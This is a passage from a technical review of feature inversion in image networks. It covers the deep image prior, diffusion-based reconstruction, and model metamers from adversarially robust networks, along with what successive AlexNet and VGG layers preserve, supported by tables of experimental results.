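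One experiment tested how far the generator determined the pictures by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator throughout, the search produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail for the units trained on altered photographs. The generator could evidently produce images unlike its training photographs when those images strongly activated a unit. This suggests that the generator doesn't dictate large-scale properties such as colour and layout, but the experiment doesn't cover fine detail.

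### The deep image prior

*Algorithmic Guarantees for Inverse Imaging with Untrained Network Priors* (2019) writes a generator as G(w; z), where w stands for its weights. A latent search keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts z. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky did the reverse in *Deep Image Prior* (2017). They filled z with random noise, kept it fixed, and adjusted the weights of an untrained network. For feature inversion, the task is to find

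w* = arg min ‖Φ(G(w; z)) − Φ₀‖²

and the reconstruction is G(w*; z). The weights start at random values, and every new code requires a new fit from the beginning.

The network is not trained on photographs, so the prior must come from its structure. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so it can easily repeat a texture across the image. The network also builds its output by enlarging coarse grids, so neighbouring pixels depend mostly on the same values and tend to be similar. Many versions use a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages, enlarges it again, and has shortcuts that carry fine detail between stages of the same size. Even with random weights, such a network tends to produce soft, blotchy patterns instead of pixel noise.

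However, the network usually has enough weights to reproduce almost any image, including noise. Its structure matters because it affects how quickly the network fits different kinds of image. Suppose each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the smooth parts of an image but only 0.1% of the error in its noise. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the smooth error and 95% of the noise error remain, so the output is a clean image. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the noise error remains, so the output includes the noise too. This is why the survey *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes early stopping as part of the method.

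A code computed from a clean photograph contains no such noise, but fine patterns unlike anything in photographs can still help an image match the code. The network's structure delays these patterns just as it delays noise. Like the change to Fourier coordinates, this structure affects which pre-image the search reaches first.

Ulyanov and colleagues replaced total variation in Mahendran and Vedaldi's method with their network and reported much better reconstructions. Photo restoration results give some idea of how strong the prior is. According to *DeepRED* (2019), the deep image prior enlarges small pictures substantially better than total variation, but not as well as methods that learn from photographs.

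An untrained network has not learned that grass is usually green, so it can't add green to grass on that basis. If a recognisable bird appears in the reconstruction, it must come from the code and the encoder's weights. Because those weights were learned from photographs, the bird does not prove that the code specified every detail.

### A recipe from 2026

Calvo-González and Fleuret used the deep image prior on DINOv2's CLS token and on its register tokens, extra vectors that aren't tied to any part of the image, and found that they preserve little of the layout. They followed a procedure that Narek Tumanyan and colleagues had published in 2022:

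1. Fill a grid the size of the image with white noise, using 32 numbers at each position, and keep it fixed.
2. Pass the grid through a U-Net to get an image.
3. Run DINOv2 on the image and calculate the squared error between the resulting token and the target token.
4. Update the U-Net's weights with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.01. If the gradient's length exceeds 10, scale it down to 10.
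5. Repeat for 20,000 steps with random noise added to the input. The noise level is 10 for the first 10,000 steps, 2 for the next 5,000, and 0.5 for the last 5,000.

If the input stayed fixed, the U-Net could turn accidental details of the grid into details of the image. Adding fresh noise at each step makes those details unreliable, so the fit must rely on coarser patterns at first. Finer detail becomes usable as the noise level falls. This schedule serves a similar purpose to blurring the gradient strongly at first and less later.

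The procedure takes a lot of computation. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the fixed grid contains 1.6 million numbers, and every step runs both networks forwards and backwards. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search needed about 300 rounds and no second network. Calvo-González and Fleuret show only pictures and report no feature-space error, so it is unclear how closely the images match the tokens.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, object that the deep image prior needs a separate optimisation for every image and produces poor reconstructions. The first objection is right. The second is harder to assess because their formula compares the network's output with the original photograph, whereas the method above compares codes.

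### How denoising produces an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a photograph, from a trace to enough to make it unrecognisable, and the network learns to estimate the noise. Subtracting this estimate from the noisy image gives an estimate of the clean photograph. Because the network trains on squared error, its best estimate is again an average, here over all photographs that could have produced the noisy image.

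To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, it estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards it, and usually adds a little fresh noise. The first estimates are very blurry, but the final image is sharp.

The earlier example of a pixel that is 0 in half of the photographs and 200 in the other half shows why. Suppose its noisy value is 120. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100, the two clean values are almost equally likely, and the best estimate is about 120. With a standard deviation of 50, 200 is about five times as likely as 0, and the estimate rises to 166. With a standard deviation of 20, the estimate is practically 200. As the noise falls, the process settles on one of the two real values instead of the average. Another run with different noise might settle on 0.

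A diffusion model can serve as the prior for inversion in two ways. The first leaves a pretrained model unchanged and guides each denoising step with the encoder's gradients. The second trains a model to take the code as an additional input.

### Guiding a pretrained model

Guidance follows from Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms and then derivatives with respect to the image gives

∇ log p(x | Φ₀) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(Φ₀ | x)

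The first term on the right points towards more probable photographs, and the denoiser supplies it. The second points towards a better match with the code. In diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used version of guidance, each step first estimates the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image xₜ and takes an ordinary denoising step to an image x′. It then corrects the result:

xₜ₋₁ = x′ − ζ ∇‖Φ(x̂₀) − Φ₀‖²

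The gradient is with respect to xₜ, so it passes back through both the encoder and the denoiser. The constant ζ sets the strength of the correction.

The approximation is poorest at the start, when x̂₀ is a blurred average of many possible photographs. An encoder's code for this average is generally not the average of the photographs' codes, so the early corrections can point in the wrong direction. If ζ is too small, the result is a realistic photograph that doesn't match the target code. If ζ is too large, the corrections can outweigh the denoiser and produce the unnatural patterns the prior is meant to prevent.

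Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used guidance for activation maximisation in a method called EnergyDPS. Instead of lowering the distance between two codes, they raise the activation s of one feature. They aim to sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's distribution of images and β sets the strength of the guidance. With β = 0.5, an activation that is 4 higher makes an image e², or about 7.4, times as likely as it would otherwise be. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from p(x), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

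Zhou and colleagues argue for drawing samples rather than searching for the single highest-scoring image. The highest-scoring image can be quite unlike a typical one. In an extreme case, the image that scores best under a smoothness penalty is a blank grey square. Tosses of a biased coin show the same effect. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads.

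EnergyDPS was tested on a large convolutional version of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on one intermediate layer. For 100 randomly chosen features, the table compares EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model by adjusting its text prompt.

| Method | Average activation | Automatic quality score | Human rating (1 to 4) |
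|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

The activations are similar because Zhou and colleagues tuned every method to reach a comparable level. Four people, who did not know which method had made the images, rated how clearly each set of four images shared a meaning. The difference is large, but it concerns how clear the pictures are. EnergyDPS matches one activation, while inversion has to match thousands at once, so these results don't show how closely guidance could match a whole code. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation.

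### Training a diffusion model on codes

The alternative is to give the denoiser the code during training. It receives a noisy photograph and the code of the clean one, and learns to estimate the noise from both. After training, it can generate an image from a code and pure noise, without gradients from the encoder.

Bordes and colleagues built such a model, called RCDM, for codes of 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50. A fully connected layer reduces each code to 512 numbers, which enter the denoiser through its normalisation layers. These layers rescale the denoiser's activations to a standard average and spread, then multiply and shift them by amounts calculated from the code. The code can therefore influence every stage of the denoiser, although its numbers are not explicitly tied to positions in the image.

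They trained a separate RCDM for each encoder. To test how well each sample matched the code it was generated from, they ran the sample back through the encoder and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their codes were to the sample's. A rank of 1 means the photograph that supplied the original code was the closest.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Mean rank of the original |
|---|---|
| DINO, without labels | 1.00 |
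| Barlow Twins, without labels | 1.00 |
| SwAV, without labels | 1.01 |
| SimCLR, without labels | 1.16 |
| With class labels | 5.65 |

This is good evidence that the samples preserve what distinguishes one photograph from another, but the rank doesn't measure how close a sample's code is to the target. The code could be fairly far from the target and still be nearer to it than to the other 49,999 codes. The higher rank for the network trained with labels also doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. Training with labels tends to bring the codes of photographs in the same class together, so a small mismatch may be enough to make another photograph's code the nearest.

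ResNet-50 produces its 2,048 numbers by averaging over positions, which discards most of the information about layout. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses the activations from just before this step, which for ResNet-50 form a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. It enlarges the grid to 32 × 32 and reduces it to 320 numbers per position with a small convolutional network. It then feeds the result to a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of an image generator that adds corrections to the original's activations. The original generator, a small version of Stable Diffusion called MiniSD, stays fixed. The corrections start at zero, so training begins from a working generator.

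Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also checked whether the encoder's most likely class was the same for the reconstruction and the original.

| Encoder | Similarity, full grid | Same class, full grid | Similarity, averaged code | Same class, averaged code |
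|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, and SwinV2 is a vision transformer. Keeping the grid clearly helped. The alignment for these two encoders is loose by the standards of a direct search, although Neukirch and colleagues describe it as very good. If two vectors have the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.61 means that the squared distance between them is 78% of their squared length. At 0.40, it is 120%, which is more than the 100% error of an image whose activations are all zero.

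Agreement on the class is also weaker evidence than it appears, because an image can be assigned the right class without closely matching the encoder's code. When Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD only the name of a class, the same three encoders classified 68%, 71% and 72% of its images correctly. In another test, ResNet-50 gave the original class to 77% of the images reconstructed from SwinV2's activations, but only 63% of those reconstructed from its own.

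Like an ordinary decoder, a model of this kind can't correct an image whose activations don't match the target. It also needs new training for every encoder and layer, which took Neukirch and colleagues 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors. Guidance avoids that training and compares the image's activations with the target at every step, but it requires back-propagation through the encoder for every image.

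### What repeated samples show

A diffusion model can produce many images from one code by starting from different noise. Ideally, it draws them from p(x | Φ₀), the distribution of all photographs that have this code. Suppose all of these photographs show a dog, and half of the dogs face left. The chance that eight samples all face left is then 1 in 256. If all eight do face left, the code and the prior together probably make that direction more likely.

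The average of many such samples would be the expected pre-image, but individual samples give more information. In the earlier example of stripes that average to plain grey, some samples would show one arrangement of stripes and the rest would show the other.

Bordes and colleagues infer that details shared by all the samples are in the code and details that vary are not. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses RCDM and the same rule for a different encoder. The rule is reliable only if the samples match the code and include every kind of photograph with that code, in roughly the right proportions.

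A sampler that ignores part of the code will vary details that the code records, and FeatInv's loose matches suggest this may happen. If the sampler covers too few of the possible photographs, its images will share details that the code does not determine. Training could encourage this because each code is usually paired with only one photograph, and a model that memorised the pairs would return nearly the same image every time. RCDM produced related images from the codes of pictures unlike those in ImageNet, which is evidence against plain memorisation. But the ranking test checks only whether the samples match the code, not whether they cover all the possibilities.

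FeatInv runs its generator with and without a general text prompt asking for a high-quality image, then uses a guidance scale to exaggerate the difference between the two results. Neukirch and colleagues chose a scale of 1.75 for full grids and 8 for averaged codes because these gave the best image statistics. A scale above one usually makes samples less varied, so their variety may understate the range of images that match the code.

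Even with a faithful sampler, a detail that the samples share can come from the prior rather than the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders, for example, produced green grass from descriptions that contained no colour information.

Samples are easier to interpret when the noise stays the same and only the code changes. Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of ConvNeXt's activations to a quarter of its strength and generated images from the original and altered codes with the same noise. They did this for five draws of noise and took the median difference at each pixel. For photographs of indigo buntings, one component mainly affected the bird's head and breast, and another mainly affected the sky.

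### When a weak prior is enough

A diffusion model can also act as the generator in a latent search, with its starting noise as z. The search must back-propagate through every denoising step, which takes too much memory when there are hundreds of them. Researchers therefore use only a few steps, although this makes the generator's images rough and blurred. Jia and colleagues tested whether such a weak prior can still recover a good image from damaged measurements. They also tried generators trained on the wrong subject, such as using a bedroom generator to recover faces.

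The comparison method is diffusion posterior sampling with a full 1,000-step model trained on the right subject. The table gives PSNR in decibels, where higher is better.

| Prior | Faces, random pixels missing | Faces, enlarged 4 times | Churches, random pixels missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, right subject | 31.98 | 26.82 | 24.15 |
| 3 steps, right subject | 33.78 | 31.27 | 24.93 |
| 3 steps, bedrooms | 32.76 | 30.34 | 24.22 |

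The three-step bedroom model recovered faces with a higher PSNR than the full face model, but the methods also differ in how they use the measurements. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the result therefore doesn't mean that weak priors are better. Comparing the two three-step models is fairer because they differ only in their training photographs. For faces with missing pixels, the bedroom model's PSNR is about 1 decibel lower than the face model's, which means roughly 26% more squared error.

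Jia and colleagues explain the result partly by the amount of information in the measurements. In a simplified mathematical model, the prior consists of M candidate images with different weights. If the measurements separate the best candidate from the rest by at least δ per measurement, the probability of choosing a wrong one is at most

C · M · exp(−δm)

where m is the number of measurements and C limits how unequal the prior's weights can be. If 30% of the values in a 256 × 256 colour image remain, m is about 59,000. Enlarging a 16 × 16 image 16 times leaves only 768 measurements. Take a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and C close to 1. With 59,000 measurements, the bound is practically zero. With 768, it is about 460, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed one.

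The other part of the explanation is that weak priors still describe how nearby pixels vary together. Jia and colleagues measured how the correlation between pixels falls with distance in generated images. The curves for a three-step bedroom model and a 20-step face model were almost identical (correlation 0.9987). When known pixels are scattered across the picture, this local structure is enough to fill the small gaps between them.

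A weak prior isn't enough when a large area is missing. When Jia and colleagues removed a square from a photograph of a church, 60% of the photograph's width and height, the face model filled the hole with something like a face. All the methods did poorly at 16-fold enlargement, but the full church model produced better images than the weak priors did.

These experiments used damaged images rather than neural network codes, so they apply to feature inversion only by analogy. A weak prior may well be enough for AlexNet's first convolution, whose code has more numbers than the image. The last layer has only 1,000 outputs, which is close to the 768 measurements with which the weak priors failed. But the number of activations is only a rough guide. If many of them repeat the same information, or none of them depends on a certain property of the image, some candidate images will produce nearly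 the same activations, and the choice between those candidates will depend on the prior.

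## Inversion without an image prior: robust networks and model metamers

The methods so far steer the search with an assumption about photographs, so part of every reconstruction may come from that assumption. The simplest fix is to drop the assumption and match only the code. With an ordinary encoder, this gives noise, because these networks respond strongly to fine patterns that people don't notice. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that the same search gives recognisable images if the encoder has been trained to resist those patterns.

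### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training uses such images as training examples. For each photograph, the procedure looks for the small change that most increases the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. It then adjusts the weights so that the network answers correctly for the altered photograph. The objective is

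min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for its correct class, δ for the change to its pixels, L for the loss and E for the average over the training photographs. The inner maximization over δ is the attack, and the outer minimization over θ is the training. Ordinary training has the same objective with δ fixed at zero.

Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ε = 3. They measured the length of δ by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, on pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 3 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by about 0.008, or two levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack started from a small random change and took seven gradient steps of length 0.5, scaling the change back to length 3 whenever it grew longer.

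They trained one set of networks on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on nine broad groups of those classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs altered by an attack of the same size.

| Training | Classes | Ordinary photographs | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9 | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Adversarial | 9 | 92.4% | 81.9% |
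| Standard | 1,000 | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Adding random noise to the training photographs is not a substitute for the attack, because a network can handle random noise well and still fail under attack. In the earlier example of a faint pattern spread over 154,587 pixel values, a change in the worst direction moves the activation about 393 times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

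### Inverting a robust network

The target code came from the next-to-last layer, which in ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers. Starting from an image x₁, Engstrom and colleagues looked for the change δ that minimises

‖Φ(x₁ + δ) − Φ(x₂)‖

where x₂ is the target photograph. They ran up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent with no smoothness penalty, jitter or generator. The starting image was either Gaussian noise or an unrelated photograph.

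With the standard network, a search that started from a photograph usually ended with an image that still looked like that photograph, even though its code was nearly identical to the target's. For example, a picture of a dog could have almost the same code as a picture of a crab. With the robust network, the result resembled the target, though not exactly, whatever the starting image. This held even for artificial patterns and for photographs from classes not seen in training, so the search wasn't just producing typical members of the network's nine classes. Activation maximisation also improved, giving recognisable features without any regulariser.

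Engstrom and colleagues judged these likenesses by eye, but they also measured how close the search could get to the target code when they limited how far it could move from the starting photograph. A small move was enough for a close match with the standard network, but the robust network required a limit much larger than the ε used in training. They take this as a sign that two images may need similar content to have similar robust codes. However, the measurement shows only that the image has to change a lot, which could also be true of adding noise, so the evidence that the image comes to look like the target is still the pictures.

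### What adversarial training explains

Engstrom and colleagues propose that adversarial training forces the network to ignore small changes that people ignore, and so to rely on features more like the ones people use. This could help a search that starts from a blank image. Suppose an encoder without this training outputs a single number, s + 10n, where s is the strength of a visible shape and n is the strength of a faint pattern. The original photograph has s = 10 and n = 0, so its code is 10. Gradient descent from a blank image changes n ten times as much as s and ends at about s = 0.1 and n = 1, which matches the code but leaves almost no shape in the image.

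An attack of length 1 can change this code by about 10, as much as removing the shape would. Adversarial training would therefore reduce the weight on the pattern. If the encoder becomes s + 0.1n, the same search ends at about s = 9.9 and n = 1, which recovers nearly all of the shape. The search also moves about ten times as far as before, which agrees with the measurement above.

This explanation doesn't explain why the robust ResNet-50 gave recognisable images even when the search started from Gaussian noise. Reducing the sensitivity to faint patterns stops the search from adding them, but it also means that little pushes the search to remove noise it started with. If the robust search in the example starts from s = 0 and n = 5, it ends with n at about 5.9. It is also unclear why the benefit extends well beyond the changes tested in training. Those have length 3 or less, but two photographs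 that differ by a quarter of the full range at a typical pixel value are about 97 apart. Engstrom and colleagues note that training with a small ε changes the network's behaviour globally, but they don't explain why.

### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour because they excite the eye's colour receptors equally. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. A model metamer is a synthetic image or sound that produces nearly the same activations at one layer of a network as a natural one. Researchers find these pre-images without an image prior and use them to compare a network with human perception. If a layer discards only information that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in its metamers.

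Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, found that people recognised metamers from early layers but not from deep ones. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, repeated the test on many more networks. To make each metamer, they started from faint noise around mid-grey and adjusted it to minimise the distance between its activations and the target's, divided by the size of the target's activations. They ran 24,000 steps, capping step length at 1 at first and halving the cap every 3,000 steps.

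The starting noise leaves many ReLUs at zero, where they pass back no gradient, and this made optimization difficult at first. Feather and colleagues therefore treated the derivative of a ReLU as 1 everywhere when it was the matched layer, and left the other ReLUs unchanged. In networks with shortcuts between layers, they matched activations only where all the branches meet, because otherwise information could bypass the matched layer and the later layers would not match.

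A metamer had to pass two checks before anyone saw it:

- Its activations had to match the photograph's better than chance. Feather and colleagues measured the match with two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio, and compared each with its values for a million random pairs of training images.
- The network had to assign the metamer and the photograph to the same one of 16 categories.

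The signal-to-noise ratio is ten times the logarithm of the target's squared size divided by the squared mismatch, so a squared mismatch that is 10% of the target's squared size gives 10 decibels. Matching the target better than unrelated images do is a weak standard, but the correlations were generally close to 1. The remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

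### What people recognised

The test used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Participants saw a photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph, so they couldn't recognise a metamer by remembering the original. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people named about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly.

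For all ten standard networks in the main comparison, people's recognition of the metamers fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers. Metamers from the early layers of most networks were fully recognisable and looked much like the originals, whereas many from late layers looked like noise. The networks classified the metamers about as well as the photographs, as the method requires. People's wrong answers for late layers showed no reliable pattern, so people don't seem to have been consistently seeing some other object.

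Feather and colleagues then tested whether changes to the network would help.

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Sometimes better at intermediate layers, close to chance at the last |
| Training on restyled photographs to reduce reliance on texture | No improvement |
| Training with random changes to the pixels | No benefit like that of adversarial training |
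| Adversarial training | Clearly better at deep layers, but still below photographs |
| Filtering to reduce aliasing in AlexNet | Much better at intermediate layers, little change at the last |

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognize in both ResNet-50 and AlexNet. This strongly supports what Engstrom and colleagues saw in their pictures, because people now had to name the object. But with only 16 options, a person can choose correctly even when the image is badly distorted, so the scores overstate how clear the metamers are.

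Feather and colleagues also added Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties on pixel range and total variation to the search on a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting images than without the penalties, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far fewer than ordinary photographs. The penalties also made the codes match less well. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first ReLU layer passed the checks, so for the test with people, the team used weaker penalties in early layers, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done. A smoothness prior can therefore account for only part of the difference between standard and robust networks. The experiment doesn't rule out that a learned prior would do better.

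### Invariances that other networks don't share

People might fail to recognise metamers because human vision differs from that of artificial networks in general. To test this, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other vision networks. The 28 networks shown the standard ResNet-50's metamers generally couldn't classify those from its late layers either. Networks did much better on metamers from other networks that had been adversarially trained. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that people recognised were largely those that other networks recognised.

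This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to individual networks and aren't necessary for recognising objects. One ResNet-50 may respond to a noise image as it does to a photograph of a bear, but other networks don't recognise a bear in it. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances without replacing them with new network-specific ones, because other networks are better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks.

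Robustness itself doesn't explain the improvement. Adversarial training makes a network respond alike to images that people can't tell apart. Metamers test the converse, whether images that produce the same response in the network look alike to people. An encoder that gave every image the same code would resist every attack, but its metamers would be whatever noise the search started from. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, P = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared the AlexNet with reduced aliasing to one whose first stage imitated the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more easily. Something else in adversarial training must help, but it isn't yet clear what.

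People may have private invariances too, in which case the results would not reveal a defect of artificial networks. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and design reduced the private invariances, so a system that recognises objects doesn't need as many as standard networks have. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show how many private invariances people have. Generating a person's metamers in the same way would require access to all the activity and connections in that person's visual system. *MAME* (2025) takes a less direct approach, using people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

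### The case for and against the prior

People use these networks on natural images, so Mahendran and Vedaldi include a prior and take comparatively little interest in how a network behaves on other images. They also want the prior to restore some of the fine detail that a classifier discards. Feather and colleagues object that a prior makes the images look more natural and so masks how far a network's invariances differ from human ones. Engstrom and colleagues add that using a prior in the search makes it difficult to separate the network's contribution from the prior's.

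Searching with a prior and searching without one answer different questions. Suppose every photograph in a collection has its own code, but countless noise images share each code. A search with a perfect prior would return the right photograph every time, and a search without one would nearly always return noise. Both results would be correct. The photograph would show that the code identifies the original among the photographs, and the noise would show that the network also gives very different images the same code.

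Bordes and colleagues' diffusion model generated images from SimCLR codes, and the codes of these images were usually closer to the original photograph's code than to any other photograph's. But in the 2023 experiments, the late-layer metamers of a SimCLR network were mostly unrecognisable. The metamers don't show that the code had lost the object, nor do the diffusion model's pictures show that the network is insensitive to the same things as people.

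Mahendran and Vedaldi's reason for dismissing unnatural images is weaker than it seems, though. The altered photographs that Engstrom and colleagues made with a standard network look almost exactly like ordinary ones, and a smoothness penalty would hardly tell them apart, yet their codes match those of other pictures. Such images are very unlikely to arise by accident, so they matter little for studying what a layer keeps about an ordinary photograph, but they matter a great deal to anyone who has to rely on the network when someone else may have altered its input.

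A robust encoder needs no separate image prior in the search because its training supplies one, as Engstrom and colleagues' title indicates. The recovered images therefore show what that encoder keeps, not what a standard one keeps. The robust ResNet-50 was much less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard one, so the two evidently use different features. This difference hardly matters to someone who only wants good pictures, and *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) uses robust features as a strong prior for reconstructing images.

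A search without a prior is also easier to apply to other kinds of data. Feather and colleagues note that the right regulariser for sound isn't obvious. They ran the metamer test without one on speech networks, with 793 possible words, and people's recognition of the metamers again fell sharply at deep layers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to graphs, which are data made of nodes and links.

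Even without a prior, the search's starting noise and its steps in pixel values influence which of the many matching images it finds, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample them evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with invariant images found by a gradient-free search. For the late layers of standard networks, the images from this search were further from the original photographs than the metamers were, but other networks recognised them far more often. A layer with unrecognisable metamers can therefore also have recognisable invariances. Unrecognisable metamers prove that a network has odd invariances, but they don't measure what share are odd.

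Using several networks together can also partly replace a prior. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. It then optimises images to match the activations of several convolutional networks, switching between networks every few steps. With a suitable search procedure, the images can look natural and recognisable even for late layers. This fits the finding about private invariances, since noise that matches one network's activations is unlikely to match the others'. But the image then depends on everything that any of the networks retains, so it can't show what a single network's layer has lost.

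## What convolutional classifiers keep from layer to layer

The founding results on what each layer of a convolutional classifier keeps date from 2014 to 2016 and concern AlexNet and two later networks, VGG-M and VGG-VD-16 (usually called VGG-16). Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for images that match each layer's activations under a smoothness penalty, while Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each AlexNet layer. Both teams found that the convolutional layers keep a recognisable copy of the photograph, but their results seem to conflict on whether colour and position survive in the deepest layers. Later work on ResNets and other convolutional networks has confirmed some of these findings and qualified others.

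### From the first layer to the class scores

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8, the last of which outputs a score for each class. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a red fox from each layer's activations. The reconstructions from the first few layers were almost exact. Up to the last pooling layer, which comes between conv5 and fc6, they still showed this particular fox, but with growing blur. From fc6 onwards, they showed parts similar but not identical to the fox's, and much of the layout was gone. Even the class scores preserved some details of the individual photograph, although they only have to predict the class.

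Mahendran and Vedaldi used the same prior setting, C = 1, for the last pooling layer and every layer after it, so a stronger prior doesn't explain the change at fc6. The network's structure is a more likely cause. The last pooling layer outputs 256 numbers for each of 36 positions, so every number still belongs to a place in the image. Each fc6 unit combines all 9,216 of these numbers, and the order of fc6's 4,096 outputs is unrelated to the layout of the image.

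The table gives the size of each code and the average feature-space error from the 2014 experiment on 100 photographs, at the smoothness weight that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for each layer.

| Layer | Numbers in the code | Smoothness weight | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 290,400 | 0.5 | 10.0% |
| conv2 | 186,624 | 0.5 | 12.4% |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 5 | 14.4% |
| conv4 | 64,896 | 5 | 13.3% |
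| conv5 | 43,264 | 50 | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 50 | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 50 | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 50 | 8.5% |

Reconstructions from fc8 have the lowest error but look least like the originals. The error at that layer compares class scores rather than images, and many different images can match the same 1,000 scores. At conv1, most activations depend on exactly where the edges are, so an image with a 10% error is still a nearly perfect reconstruction.

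Most of the jump in error at conv5 comes from a stronger smoothness penalty, not from a sudden loss of information. The error rises from 14.0% at the ReLU just before conv5 to 25.7% at conv5, but the smoothness weight rises tenfold at the same point. With the weight left at 5, the error at conv5 is only 15.4%.

The check with 24 random starts per photograph is least reassuring for the deepest layers, so Mahendran and Vedaldi rely more on classification there. With a suitable C, AlexNet usually assigned more than 80% of the reconstructions to the original photograph's class, even though many from deep layers look odd to a person. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Classification is a weaker test for fc8 than for earlier layers because the search directly matches the fc8 scores, and the largest score determines the class.

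### What varies between reconstructions

Reconstructing an image several times from the same code shows which changes to the image the code is invariant to. In VGG-VD-16, these changes grew with depth, from small differences in pose at the second convolution of the last block to large differences in layout at fc7, a fully connected layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi made four reconstructions from each code for pictures of a spoonbill, a monkey and an abstract painting. In those from the convolutional layer, the spoonbill's body varied slightly in pose, and its legs were arranged differently in each image. In those from fc7, several copies of the bird or its parts appeared at different places and sizes, as they had for the flamingo in AlexNet.

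ImageNet has no class for the abstract painting and, according to Mahendran and Vedaldi, no training picture like it. The reconstructions all had much the same texture, but the corners, edges and colours of the patches at any given place differed between them. The codes evidently describe visual patterns in general and not just the 1,000 classes. They also seem to record the kind of texture much better than how its pieces fit together.

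Reconstructions from VGG-VD-16's fc7 layer often showed parts of the image enlarged. The monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of the painting were about 70% larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that this network represents fine detail better and so favours large, detailed objects. The smoothness penalty also favours larger patches, because they have less edge for their area, but it can't be the whole explanation, because reconstructions from the other networks used the same penalty and were less enlarged.

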